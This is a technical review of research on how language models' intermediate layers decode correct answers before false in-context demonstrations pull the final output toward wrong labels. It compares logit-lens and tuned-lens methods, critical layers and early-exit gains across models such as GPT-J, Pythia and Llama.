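On average, decoding from a middle layer only partly makes up for false demonstrations. GPT-J's middle-layer accuracy with false demonstrations is about 11 points above guessing, a little more than a third of the roughly 29-point margin that its final layer reaches with correct demonstrations.

The curves show no stage at which GPT-J classifies well despite false demonstrations. In the early layers, accuracy is about the same with correct and false demonstrations, but it is modest in both cases. By layer 16, accuracy with correct demonstrations has almost reached its final value, but accuracy with false ones is already 16 points lower. This is consistent with GPT-J starting to compute the right answer and then beginning to use the false labels before it has finished.

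An average also can't show what happened to any particular input. The fall of 10.3 points after layer 16 is a net loss of 103 correct answers per thousand inputs. Perhaps 103 inputs changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, or perhaps 250 became wrong while 147 became right. One would have to follow individual inputs through the layers to claim that the model had many correct answers and then discarded them.

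*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) seems to supply the cleaner result. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, eight examples of labelling a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". All eight examples had the label "cat", and every new case was a dog. A control prompt had a balanced mixture of labels. Under the logit lens, accuracy was close to 100% at layers 9 to 11 for both prompts. It then dropped to 0% by layer 14 with the all-"cat" prompt, while the control ended at 49%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

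The 100% accuracy is less informative than it looks because it is the share of dog descriptions for which "dog" is more probable than "cat". A layer that favoured "dog" for every input, including cat descriptions, would also score 100%. The control prompt gives some reason to suspect this, since accuracy fell by half there too, and balanced labels should not make a model lose an answer it had already computed. Liu argues that using the same lens and target word for both prompts cancels any systematic bias. That reasonably defends the difference between the two prompts, but showing that the middle layers could distinguish dogs from cats would require lens readings for cat descriptions as well. Calibrated accuracy is useful for this reason, and the GPT-J curves, which use it, never come near 100% with false demonstrations.

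In tasks that a model can't do without examples, a middle layer might not contain a correct answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on two such tasks, where accuracy without examples is at chance. In one, the model has to infer from the examples which arithmetic operation is in use, and in the other it has to learn the meanings of invented words. The researchers gave one example a wrong answer and left the rest correct, then applied the logit lens to a version of the prompt that asked for the rule.

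In the early layers, the lens gave almost no probability to either the right or the wrong rule, and both emerged together in the late layers. At the latest layer, the right rule had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0 when all the examples were correct. Separate probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, so the information was present before the lens could decode it. The early agreement in the 2023 curves therefore probably depends on tasks such as sentiment, where the model can make a fair guess from the input alone.

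### Random labels and mixtures of right and wrong ones

Early exit also beats the full model when the labels are random or half-correct. The curves have the same general shape as with permuted labels, but GPT-J loses only about half as much accuracy by the final layer. If the loss were proportional to the number of wrong labels, GPT-J would lose 14 points with half-correct labels and about 18 with random labels, which would be wrong about 63% of the time on average across these datasets. The observed losses are 12 and 15 points. A plausible reason for the smaller loss with random labels is that the wrong ones follow no rule, so the model has no consistent pattern to copy.

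As Halawi and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from 20 to 80%, GPT-J's average accuracy changed smoothly at every layer, not only at the output. Accuracy can change much more abruptly on individual tasks and prompts. When Liu varied how many of eight examples had the misleading label, Qwen3-8B still answered 42% of cases correctly with seven misleading labels, but none with eight. The effect of a single corrective example also depended on its position, as it raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed directly before the new case but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

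An average over fourteen datasets and thousands of random prompts would hide such jumps. If accuracy collapsed at 30% wrong labels on one dataset and at 70% on another, the average would decline gradually between them. The average also gives little information about tasks that depend entirely on the examples. By simple interpolation, one wrong label in eight would lower GPT-J's accuracy by about 3.5 points. In the experiments of Jiao and colleagues, a single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong followed the corrupted example.

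### Early exit with correct examples

Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find some overthinking even when every demonstration was correct. They report that decoding at the critical layer, where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final value, improves accuracy with correct demonstrations on most datasets in every model. For GPT2-XL, they also mention a net benefit from removing the late layers or only their attention heads. In their table, however, GPT2-XL does slightly worse with correct demonstrations after either change, so "net" may refer to correct and false prompts taken together.

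A majority of datasets can improve while the average falls. If nine datasets each gained one point and five each lost six, the average would fall by 1.5 points, the same as the change in the table for GPT-J at layer 16. In all three models with published averages, exiting early with correct labels changes accuracy by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Gains this small are much weaker evidence of overthinking than GPT-J's 10-point gain with false labels.

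The authors suggest that the cause could be a mismatch between pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next word of ordinary text, and the classification task. The choice of measure may also contribute. The later layers partly serve to make a label a likely next word at all. Calibrated accuracy doesn't measure this, but it falls if those layers even slightly disturb the ranking of the labels.

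## The critical layer and how consistent it is across tasks and models

Halawi and colleagues report that, within each model, accuracy with correct demonstrations and accuracy with false ones diverge at the same layers on almost all datasets. They call these the critical layers. If the layers are the same for film reviews and news articles, that would suggest that false labels take effect at a fixed stage of a model's processing, whatever the task. The strength of this evidence depends on how they locate the layers, because a rule for picking a dividing point can return one even for a curve that has none.

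### Half of the final gap

The formal definition is in a footnote of the 2023 paper. Let $\Delta(l)$ be the accuracy gap after layer $l$, and let $L$ be the number of layers. The critical layer is the first at which the gap reaches half of its final value:

$$l^{*} = \min\{\, l : \Delta(l) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(L) \,\}.$$

Two hypothetical models each have 28 layers and a final gap of 28 points. In the first, the gap is zero through layer 13 and jumps to 28 points at layer 14. In the second, it grows by one point at every layer.

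| Layer | Gap when it jumps | Gap when it grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 14 | 28 | 14 |
| 21 | 28 | 21 |
| 28 | 28 | 28 |

Half of the final gap is 14 points, and both models reach it at layer 14. This gives them the same critical layer, although one has a sudden break and the other is steady, with no special layer. Under this definition, any model with a positive final gap has a critical layer, because the last layer always meets the condition. Having a critical layer therefore doesn't show that the curves diverge sharply.

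One could measure sharpness by counting the layers the gap takes to grow from a quarter to three quarters of its final value. This count is zero for the jump and fourteen for the steady growth (from layer 7 to layer 21).

GPT-J's average gap, 16.3 points at layer 16 and 28.1 at layer 28, gives a partial check on whether the gap opens suddenly. If it had opened completely at layer 14, it would have been about 28 points by layer 16, while steady growth would have made it 16. From layer 16 upwards, GPT-J's results therefore resemble steady growth, with 42% of the gap opening in the last twelve layers. Averaging can make sudden jumps look gradual if they happen at different layers on different datasets, but that can't be the explanation here if the gap starts to open at the same layer on nearly all the datasets.

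The first half of the rise in GPT-J's accuracy gap may still be sharp. The paper describes the two accuracies as similar in the early layers, so the gap probably stays small for about a dozen layers, opens quickly to around half its final size, and then widens by about a point per layer. GPT-NeoX comes closer to a sharp rise followed by a plateau, with its gap reaching 98% of its final size by layer 32 of 44. GPT2-XL's gap reaches 74% by layer 30 of 48, a little ahead of the 63% that steady growth would give.

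The rule is also sensitive to noise when the final gap is small. On a single dataset, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 2.1. If the final gap is 28 points, the threshold is 14, and noise alone won't produce a gap that large. If the final gap is only 4 points, the threshold is 2, and a layer with no real gap would exceed it about 17% of the time. Because the critical layer is the first one over the threshold, these false crossings can only make it earlier.

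### The critical layers of four models

GPT-J's curves diverge between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The 2023 paper also gives critical layers for three other models and describes the remaining seven as similar. The table lists these layers alongside the exit layers from the paper's counts of datasets. It converts both to a share of model depth because layer 13 is almost halfway up GPT-J but less than a third of the way up GPT-NeoX.

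| Model | Layers | Critical layer | Exit layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | not given | 36 (75%) |
| GPT-J | 28 | 13–14 (46–50%) | 16 (57%) |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | not given | 27 (61%) |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 24 | not given | 14 (58%) |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 32 | not given | 13 (41%) |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 32 | 9 (28%) | 5 (16%) |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 36 | not given | 16 (44%) |
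| Llama2-7B | 32 | 13–17 (41–53%) | 19 (59%) |
| GPT-2, instruction-tuned | probably 12 | not given | 7 (58%) |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 28 | not given | 17 (61%) |
| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 44 | 10–13 (23–30%) | 32 (73%) |

The critical layer is impressively consistent across datasets for GPT-J. It varies more for Llama2-7B, where it ranges over five layers, or about a sixth of the model. It is less than a third of the way up in Pythia-6.9B and the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX but about halfway up in GPT-J and Llama2-7B, so knowing it for one model would not help much in finding it for another.

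Halawi and colleagues suggest that the curves diverge at the critical layers because a model encodes whether a demonstration is correct only after them. Only attention heads beyond that depth could then treat true and false labels differently. GPT-J doesn't clearly show later critical layers for harder tasks, though this explanation might lead one to expect them, since judging whether two sentences are paraphrases should take more processing than recognising an article about sport. The curves diverge at the same depth for all but two of its sixteen datasets. Four of the sixteen involve comparing two pieces of text, so at least two of those four must diverge at the same depth as most of the simpler datasets.

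The critical layer could also fall at a fixed depth because of how the model builds answers in general, whether or not the labels are false. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors at each layer with the final vector in models from Llama 2 to Llama 4 and several other families, using prompts about science, school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In almost every model, the similarity at a given depth varied little between inputs, and the paper concludes that how processing develops across layers depends mostly on the model. If label words become readable at about layer 13 of GPT-J on any task, a gap that was there earlier would become visible at that layer on every dataset. The 2023 results can't distinguish this from the explanation given in the 2023 paper, because every curve came from the logit lens.

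### Why the best exit layer can be somewhere else

It is easy to confuse the critical layer with the exit layer. The critical layer depends on the difference between two accuracy curves, while a good exit layer depends on whether accuracy with false demonstrations is higher there than at the top. Here are four layers of an invented 28-layer model:

| Layer | Accuracy, correct demonstrations | Accuracy, false demonstrations | Gap |
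|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 46% | 4 |
| 14 | 60% | 47% | 13 |
| 18 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| 28 | 66% | 40% | 26 |

The critical layer is layer 14, where the gap between accuracy with correct and with false demonstrations reaches half its final value. Accuracy with false demonstrations keeps rising until layer 18, because the gap can widen while both accuracies rise. With false demonstrations, stopping the model at layer 14 would therefore give accuracy 3 points lower than stopping at layer 18. If accuracy with false demonstrations had stayed at 50% from layer 18 to the final layer while accuracy with correct demonstrations rose to 76%, the model would still have a critical layer, but there would be no overthinking.

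In GPT-J and Llama2-7B, the exit layer is a few layers above the critical layer. In the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX, it is at least nineteen layers above. In Pythia-6.9B, the exit layer comes first, at layer 5, and the critical layer is layer 9. Accuracy with false demonstrations was therefore higher at layer 5, before half of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations had opened, than at the final layer.

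Such an early exit may beat the full model without recovering the correct answers. On a two-label dataset where false demonstrations have pushed the final accuracy down to 40%, a layer that carries no information about the input still scores about 50%. Layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B does better than the last layer on 11 of 16 datasets, and some of those wins could come from guessing. An exit layer therefore has to beat guessing as well as the last layer to show that it recovers correct answers. GPT-J's layer 16 beats both on average.

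Across the eleven models and sixteen datasets, the exit layer beats the last layer in 139 of 176 comparisons, or 79%. Halawi and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose the exit layers, and they don't explain why two of the models have different exit layers in the table of average accuracies. They did separate selection from testing when they switched off attention heads, choosing the heads using one toy dataset and testing the effect on the fourteen real ones.

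The 10% chance of 11 or more wins by luck holds only for a layer fixed in advance, and choosing the best layer afterwards raises it. For a rough estimate, suppose that a model has eight effectively different depths, since neighbouring layers behave alike, and that none of them is really better than the last layer. The best of the eight would then win on at least 11 datasets 59% of the time, on at least 13 about 8% of the time, and on at least 14 less than 2% of the time.

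By this standard, the results for the four models with 11 wins aren't individually evidence of overthinking, but those for Llama2-7B (16 wins), GPT-J (15) and GPT-NeoX (14) clearly are. If the models were independent, the probability of all eleven reaching at least 11 wins by luck would be only about 0.3%. They aren't quite independent, because they share the datasets and some share training text. Still, the counts support overthinking as a general tendency in these models much better than they support any particular exit layer.

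### Model size and instruction tuning

The paper's instruction-tuned GPT2-XL is probably the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers rather than 48. Hugging Face, which hosts the model the paper cites, lists it at 137 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, whereas GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion. The paper's figures show this model's exit at layer 7. In a 48-layer model, that would be 15% of the way up, the shallowest exit in the figures relative to model depth. In a 12-layer model, it would be 58% of the way up, close to the relative depth of the exits in GPT-J, Llama2-7B and the smallest Pythia. Pythia-6.9B would then be the only model with an exit in its lowest third.

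The four Pythia models are the best test of whether size affects overthinking, since the research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same text. From the smallest model (410 million parameters) to the largest (12 billion), early exit wins on 11, 12, 11 and 11 datasets. The exit layers are at 58%, 41%, 16% and 44% of depth, with no obvious pattern. This is likely because accuracy with false demonstrations varies little across many of the layers in these models, so small fluctuations decide which layer scores best.

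Because the GPT-2 comparison is in doubt, only two same-size pairs remain for judging the effect of instruction tuning. Exiting early does better on 15 datasets for GPT-J before tuning and 13 after, and on 14 for GPT-NeoX before and 11 after. The exit layer moves from 16 to 17 in GPT-J and from 27 to 32 in GPT-NeoX. Two pairs are too few to show whether tuning has an effect, particularly if the authors chose the layers after seeing the curves.

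More recent evidence agrees with the direction of the change. Wei and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and found that the scores decoded from the tuned model's intermediate layers came to resemble its final scores at later layers than the base model's did. They attribute this to the training, which rewards the final output. They also found that larger models were usually better suited to early exit, which they attribute to the greater redundancy that comes with more layers and parameters. Neither finding concerns mislabelled examples. A middle layer that resembles the last one more closely will share more of its mistakes, so larger models won't necessarily gain more accuracy from an early exit when their demonstrations are false.

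The same study includes Pythia-12B, one of the eleven models of 2023, at several stages of its training. Early in training, the similarity between each layer and the last rises in nearly a straight line with depth. By the final checkpoint, after 143,000 training steps, similarity is low across a stretch of middle layers. Halawi and colleagues rejected the suspicion that overthinking is a symptom of too little training, because the better-trained Llama2-7B shows it too. In Pythia-12B, more training made the middle layers less like the output, so the two could still disagree. But these similarities don't measure whether the middle layers were right when they disagreed.

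### Fifteen ways of asking about the same reviews

Each real dataset in the main experiments has a single prompt format, so comparing datasets can't show how much the curves depend on wording. The fifteen formats for the SST-2 film reviews can. The rise and fall appears in the ten formats that use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels, but not in four with less direct labels.

The layout of the prompt doesn't explain this split. Four of the ten formats with the rise and fall present the review as running text, for example as critics' notes on a month's films or as part of an encyclopedia article, and the model has to supply the next word of a sentence. The other six use labelled lines such as "Review" and "Answer". Of the four formats without the rise and fall, one uses running text and three use labelled lines.

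The remaining format gives poor results even with correct demonstrations. The model has to complete a sentence beginning with "I", and the labels are "liked" and "hated". These are as clearly linked to sentiment as "good" and "bad", so a link between the label words and the input is not enough to make the method work. The sentence may be a poor prompt, since "I" can introduce almost anything.

On SST-2, labels such as "True" and "False" or "yes" and "no" removed the rise and fall, but results on other datasets make the role of label words less certain. Six of the fourteen real datasets include labels of this type, among them two on whether a statement follows from a passage and one on hate speech. GPT-J does better at layer 16 than at the last layer on all but one of the sixteen datasets, which means it does better there on at least five of these six.

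The two findings may be compatible, because they use different criteria. The finding on the fifteen formats requires accuracy to climb and then decline, while the dataset counts require only that layer 16 beat the last layer. Layer 16 can do that with chance-level accuracy if false demonstrations push the last layer below chance. Comparing layer 16 with chance on those six datasets would settle whether correct answers can be decoded from it.

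A format can have a critical layer without showing overthinking. Wherever false demonstrations lower the final accuracy, the gap between accuracy with true and false demonstrations reaches half its final value at some layer, whether or not accuracy with false demonstrations was ever higher than at the final layer. Even if a model's critical layer were 13 or 14 in all fifteen formats, there would be no reason to stop there in the four formats without overthinking.

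### Early answers in newer models

The newest model in the 2023 study is Llama2-7B. The most direct test of whether the study's findings hold for newer models would be to repeat the experiments on Llama 3, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, permuting labels on many datasets and measuring bias-corrected accuracy at every layer. The closest recent studies are narrower in scope.

Wei and colleagues asked whether modern models can save time by stopping early. A model that writes a long text runs all its layers for each token, so skipping the upper ones would make it faster, provided that the result stays the same. Their score combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity to the final layer:

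$$w_l = \frac{L-l}{L}, \qquad A_l = \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha}\, w_l^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\tilde{S}_l$ is the cosine similarity between layer $l$ and the last layer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of similarity relative to speed. A model's overall score is the average of $A_l$ over all layers but the last. The scores have a narrow range. With equal weights, a model whose layers all had a cosine similarity of 1 to the last would average only about 0.67, because exits near the top skip few layers. If the rescaling turns zero into one half, a model whose intermediate layers had a cosine similarity of zero to the last would still average about 0.47.

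They also measured how much of the model could be skipped, using an idealised rule that is given the last layer's scores in advance. For each token, the rule takes the answer from the first layer whose scores are similar enough to the final ones, with the required similarity set so that accuracy fell by no more than about 5 points. The result is meant as an upper limit, since no usable system could have the final scores without running the whole model. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

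| Model | Score | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama2-7B, a saving of 4.69% is about one and a half of its 32 layers per token. For Llama3-8B, the saving is less than a tenth of a layer. Wei and colleagues describe a decline in the potential for early exit across generations. This fits the Llama family, where the score falls from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.47 in later versions. In the Qwen family, however, the score rises from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, has the highest score. Even for that model, the idealised rule could skip at most about 7% of the layers.

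These numbers look very different from those of 2023, when stopping Llama2-7B at layer 19 removed 41% of its layers and improved accuracy with false demonstrations on every dataset. But the idealised rule looks for an early layer that agrees with the last one, whereas overthinking means that an early layer is right and the last one is wrong. On a prompt with swapped labels, the rule would select the layers that best reproduce the wrong answer. The later study's prompts also contained no worked examples, true or false.

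The type of task also explains part of the difference. *LayerSkip* (2024), a project that trained models to allow early exits, found that ordinary models keep fairly good accuracy at earlier layers on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but lose most of it on open-ended writing. Classification takes one token chosen from two or four candidates, while writing takes many tokens chosen from a vocabulary of thousands, and each mistake can cause more. If a middle layer picked an acceptable token 95% of the time, all of the first twenty tokens would be acceptable only 36% of the time. The 2023 study's gains from early exit come entirely from classification, so they give little reason to expect that a model could write better code from layer 16 after vulnerable examples.

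The similarity curves raise a practical problem for anyone repeating the 2023 design. In Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, similarity to the final layer stays low for most of the stack and rises steeply only near the top, while in Llama2-7B it rises earlier and more smoothly. Logit lens readings may therefore become informative at later layers in the newer models, which alone could move the measured critical layers up. Qwen2-7B is an extreme case, with similarity of the decoded scores low or even negative in most layers. However, calibrated accuracy depends only on the ranking between two label words, which can be useful even when similarity over the whole vocabulary is low.

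Two other studies from 2026 gave newer models misleading examples, but Jiao and colleagues used rules that the models can't guess without examples, and Liu gave every example the same label.

In Liu's experiment, too, the critical layer can depend on the definition used. Liu reports that the single-label prompt and the balanced control diverge at layer 3 of 16, based on a statistical test with a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-24}$, but they agree again at layers 9 to 11 and separate for good only after that. The p-value does not measure the size of the difference. The final accuracies are 49% and 0%, so the 2023 rule would place the critical layer where the gap first reaches 24.5 points, half the final gap. That would be layer 3 if the gap there was large enough, and otherwise somewhere between layers 12 and 14.

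## The tuned lens and the repeat of the experiment

All the curves in the 2023 study come from the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if every later layer added nothing. If that assumption distorts the readings, the critical layers and the gains from early exit could be partly a product of the decoder. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens, a decoder that replaces the assumption with values learned from data, and used it to repeat the false-demonstration experiment on models for which the logit lens works badly.

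### How far off the logit lens can be

The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for GPT-Neo, the 2021 model family that preceded GPT-NeoX. On a passage about transformers, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. For BLOOM, a multilingual open model from 2022, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just received rather than a plausible next token.

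Even where the readings look sensible, they can be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of every token over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same two averages for every token, even if it were wrong at each individual position. The difference between the averages is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

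$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ is the final layer's distribution and $q$ is the lens's. It is zero only when the two are identical. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so its average probability for the tokens that the model favours was typically 16 to 32 times too low. For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters is 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005.

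This measurement already includes nostalgebraist's workaround, which passes the middle vector through the model's real last layer before decoding it. Belrose and colleagues argue that bias in the lens makes it hard to treat the readings as a belief that the model revises layer by layer. A rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, but anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers.

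### A learned constant, then a learned matrix

The tuned lens changes the logit lens in two steps. The first replaces the zero that stands for the missing layers with a vector $b_l$, learned separately for each layer:

$$s^{l} = \text{Norm}(x^{l} + b_l)\,W_U.$$

Suppose that the layers after 16 lower the score of "Positive" relative to "Negative" by 1.5 on every text. The logit lens skips those layers, so at layer 16 it overstates the relative score of "Positive" by 1.5. A suitable $b_{16}$ subtracts this excess. That should make the probabilities more realistic but barely change the curves of the 2023 study, since calibrated accuracy depends only on how the inputs rank.

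The second step deals with what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. They found signs of this in Pythia-12B by comparing how the entries of its vectors vary together at each layer. Layer 4 introduces two entries with far more variance than the rest. With those two removed, the patterns at any two layers become less alike the further apart the layers are, and in general the final layer's pattern often differs sharply from those before it. Their remedy is a learned matrix $A_l$, which translates layer $l$'s format into the one the output layer uses:

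$$s^{l} = \text{Norm}(x^{l}A_l + b_l)\,W_U.$$

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers each, and the unembedding computes the score difference between "Positive" and "Negative" from the first. If layer 16 stores sentiment in the second number, as +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, the logit lens would miss it and have a calibrated accuracy of about 50%. A matrix that copies the second number into the first would raise the accuracy to 100%.

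Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix and $b_l$ as zero, which makes the tuned lens the same as the logit lens. The tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding, so it has fewer parameters to train. For BLOOM-560M, whose vectors have 1,024 entries and whose vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, a new unembedding would need about 257 million parameters per layer, while $A_l$ needs about one million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding for each layer also took longer and often gave worse predictions.

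### Training on the model's own output

To fit $A_l$ and $b_l$, one runs ordinary text through the frozen model and minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution at layer $l$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{l}\big) \Big].$$

Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on text from the same source as the model's training data. BLOOM had no public validation set, so they used the Pile, a large open text collection. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total, and took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the same settings, also with text from the Pile, to train lenses for models that answer questions about images.

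This objective doesn't use the true answer. Suppose the final layer gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 and "Negative" 0.2. A lens that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits, and one that reverses the two has a divergence of 1.2 bits. These numbers are the same whether the review is positive or negative. If the model is wrong about a review, a lens that decoded the right label would have a higher divergence than one that reproduced the mistake.

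A sentiment probe is trained on correct answers, while the tuned lens is trained only to predict the model's output. Halawi and colleagues place the tuned lens between a probe and simply removing the later layers, because its parameters are trained, but not for a particular classification task.

The tuned lens can perform some of the later layers' computation even though it is trained on the model's output. Its matrix has a million entries or more and can apply any nearly linear transformation of the vector in one step, including one that the model would carry out ten layers later. Barez and colleagues warn that this can hide intermediate steps and make the readings resemble the final output. They cite a 2026 finding that the tuned lens skips more intermediate computation than the logit lens does. The tuned lens is therefore better for predicting the output from a middle layer, but it may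 be worse at locating the layer where the model itself reaches an answer.

### What the learned lens repairs

Belrose and colleagues report that the tuned lens has much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and lower perplexity on every model they tested. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The improvement on BLOOM-560M appeared whether or not the lens included the model's last layer.

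*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the accuracy at each layer of a twelve-layer model, measured on 204,800 tokens. Accuracy is the share of positions where the most probable token was the right one.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens adds between 5 and 8 points of accuracy through most of the model and nothing at the last layer, where both lenses give the model's real output. Accuracy follows the same overall pattern across layers, but the middle layers look more accurate relative to the last. The measured overthinking effect could therefore be larger under the tuned lens than under the logit lens, even with the same model and prompts.

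Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found something similar in a transformer built from units he designed to be easy to interpret. A tuned lens showed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the raw lens did.

The gain doesn't extend to every model or kind of token. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the two lenses on vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens made 1.8 points more of these vectors interpretable than the logit lens did in one of four model pairings, and did worse in the other three. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a restricted tuned lens that could rescale each entry of a vector but not mix entries slightly lowered readability on most of six models. This result is consistent with mixing being what matters, though the experiment doesn't test the full tuned lens. In *Predicting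 Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the tuned lens removed an anomaly at the last layer of a Qwen model but not at the last layer of Google's Gemma.

### Whether the lens uses what the model uses

A trained decoder can succeed by relying on features that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by altering the model's vectors. First they searched for the direction in a layer's vectors that mattered most to the lens. They measured the importance of a direction by replacing each vector's component along it with the average for the dataset and recording how much the lens's output changed, in bits of KL divergence. They then looked for the most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. (They used the average rather than zero because a model can depend on a component that is large but nearly constant, in which case zeroing it would do damage unrelated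 to any information it carries.)

Next, they made the same replacements in the model, ran its remaining layers and recorded the change in its real output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction affected the lens a lot and the model only slightly, but even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output a little, by at least 0.002 bits.

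A direction could matter to both the lens and the model but change their outputs in different ways, so Belrose and colleagues also compared the changes. At each layer of Pythia-160M, they took the ten most important directions and replaced a vector's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. They then measured how similar the resulting changes were in the lens's and the model's output distributions. The similarity increased with depth and was somewhat higher at every layer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

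These checks provide stronger evidence than the correlations behind most lens readings, because they involve changing the model's internal state and measuring the effects. They rule out a lens that relies entirely on information the model doesn't use. But the models are small, and the first test used text from the Pile. When labels are swapped, later layers might respond to a familiar direction in an unfamiliar way, and high average agreement on ordinary text is little evidence of whether they do.

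### The experiment again, on BLOOM and GPT-Neo

Belrose and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment on BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, again measuring calibrated accuracy. They plot the results for SICK, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It has three labels ("True", "False" and "Not sure"), so chance accuracy is about 33%.

With false demonstrations, accuracy in all three models peaked in an early layer at about 0.40 to 0.45, which is 7 to 12 points above chance, and fell to chance by the last layer. If each accuracy is based on 1,000 inputs, as in the original study, its standard error is about 1.5 points, and the best of a few dozen layers would exceed chance by around two standard errors through luck alone. Even a peak of 0.40 is more than four standard errors above chance, so the middle layers probably carry some information about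 the right answer. As with GPT-J in the original experiments, they recover only part of it.

The repeat matters because a different decoder, on different models, gives the same rise and fall. A flaw specific to the logit lens, such as its use of zero for the missing layers, can't explain both results. The two studies are not fully independent, though. Both decoders end with the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and Danny Halawi and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the 2023 study with one other person, also co-wrote the tuned-lens paper.

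The evidence is also narrow. The largest of the three models has 2.7 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-J, and all three date from 2021 or 2022. Belrose and colleagues state that an intermediate layer beats the last one for most models and tasks, but they plot results for only one of the original fourteen datasets. They say that the original method can't be applied to BLOOM and GPT-Neo because the logit lens has high perplexity there, though high perplexity doesn't guarantee poor calibrated accuracy. Running both lenses on GPT-J or Llama2-7B and comparing the critical layers would test more directly how much the choice of decoder matters.

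The GPT-Neo results may also be harder to interpret. In the perplexity measurements, the lens for this family kept the model's last layer, as in nostalgebraist's workaround. That layer's attention heads can bring in information from the demonstrations. If the SICK experiment used the same version, an early GPT-Neo reading passes the early layer's vectors through one more round of attention, so it may include information that the early layer did not yet hold at the last position. The SICK result for BLOOM-560M may not have this problem, because the researchers tested lenses for that model both with and without the last layer.

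*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a related result in newer models, including Google's Gemma 4, without using false labels. Its sequences come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that switches between unseen states and emits symbols with fixed probabilities, so the correct next-symbol probabilities are known exactly. Readings from intermediate layers with a standard tuned lens were closer to these probabilities than the models' final output was.

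The lens is trained to match the final output, so it can't have learned the right probabilities from its training target. But a middle layer could be closer to the true probabilities just because it is less confident. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a reading of 0.5 and 0.5 diverges less from them than a final output of 0.9 and 0.1, even though it gives no information about which symbol is likelier. The advantage of the middle layers there may therefore not be the same phenomenon as the decline that false demonstrations cause.

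### What ordinary text teaches the lens

The tuned lens learns from ordinary text which final output usually follows from a given state of a middle layer. If a layer's vectors reveal little about the next token, for example, the lens can do no better than predict common words. After forty mislabelled examples, the later layers may treat a state quite differently than they do in ordinary text, so the training text matters when interpreting the repeat of the experiment.

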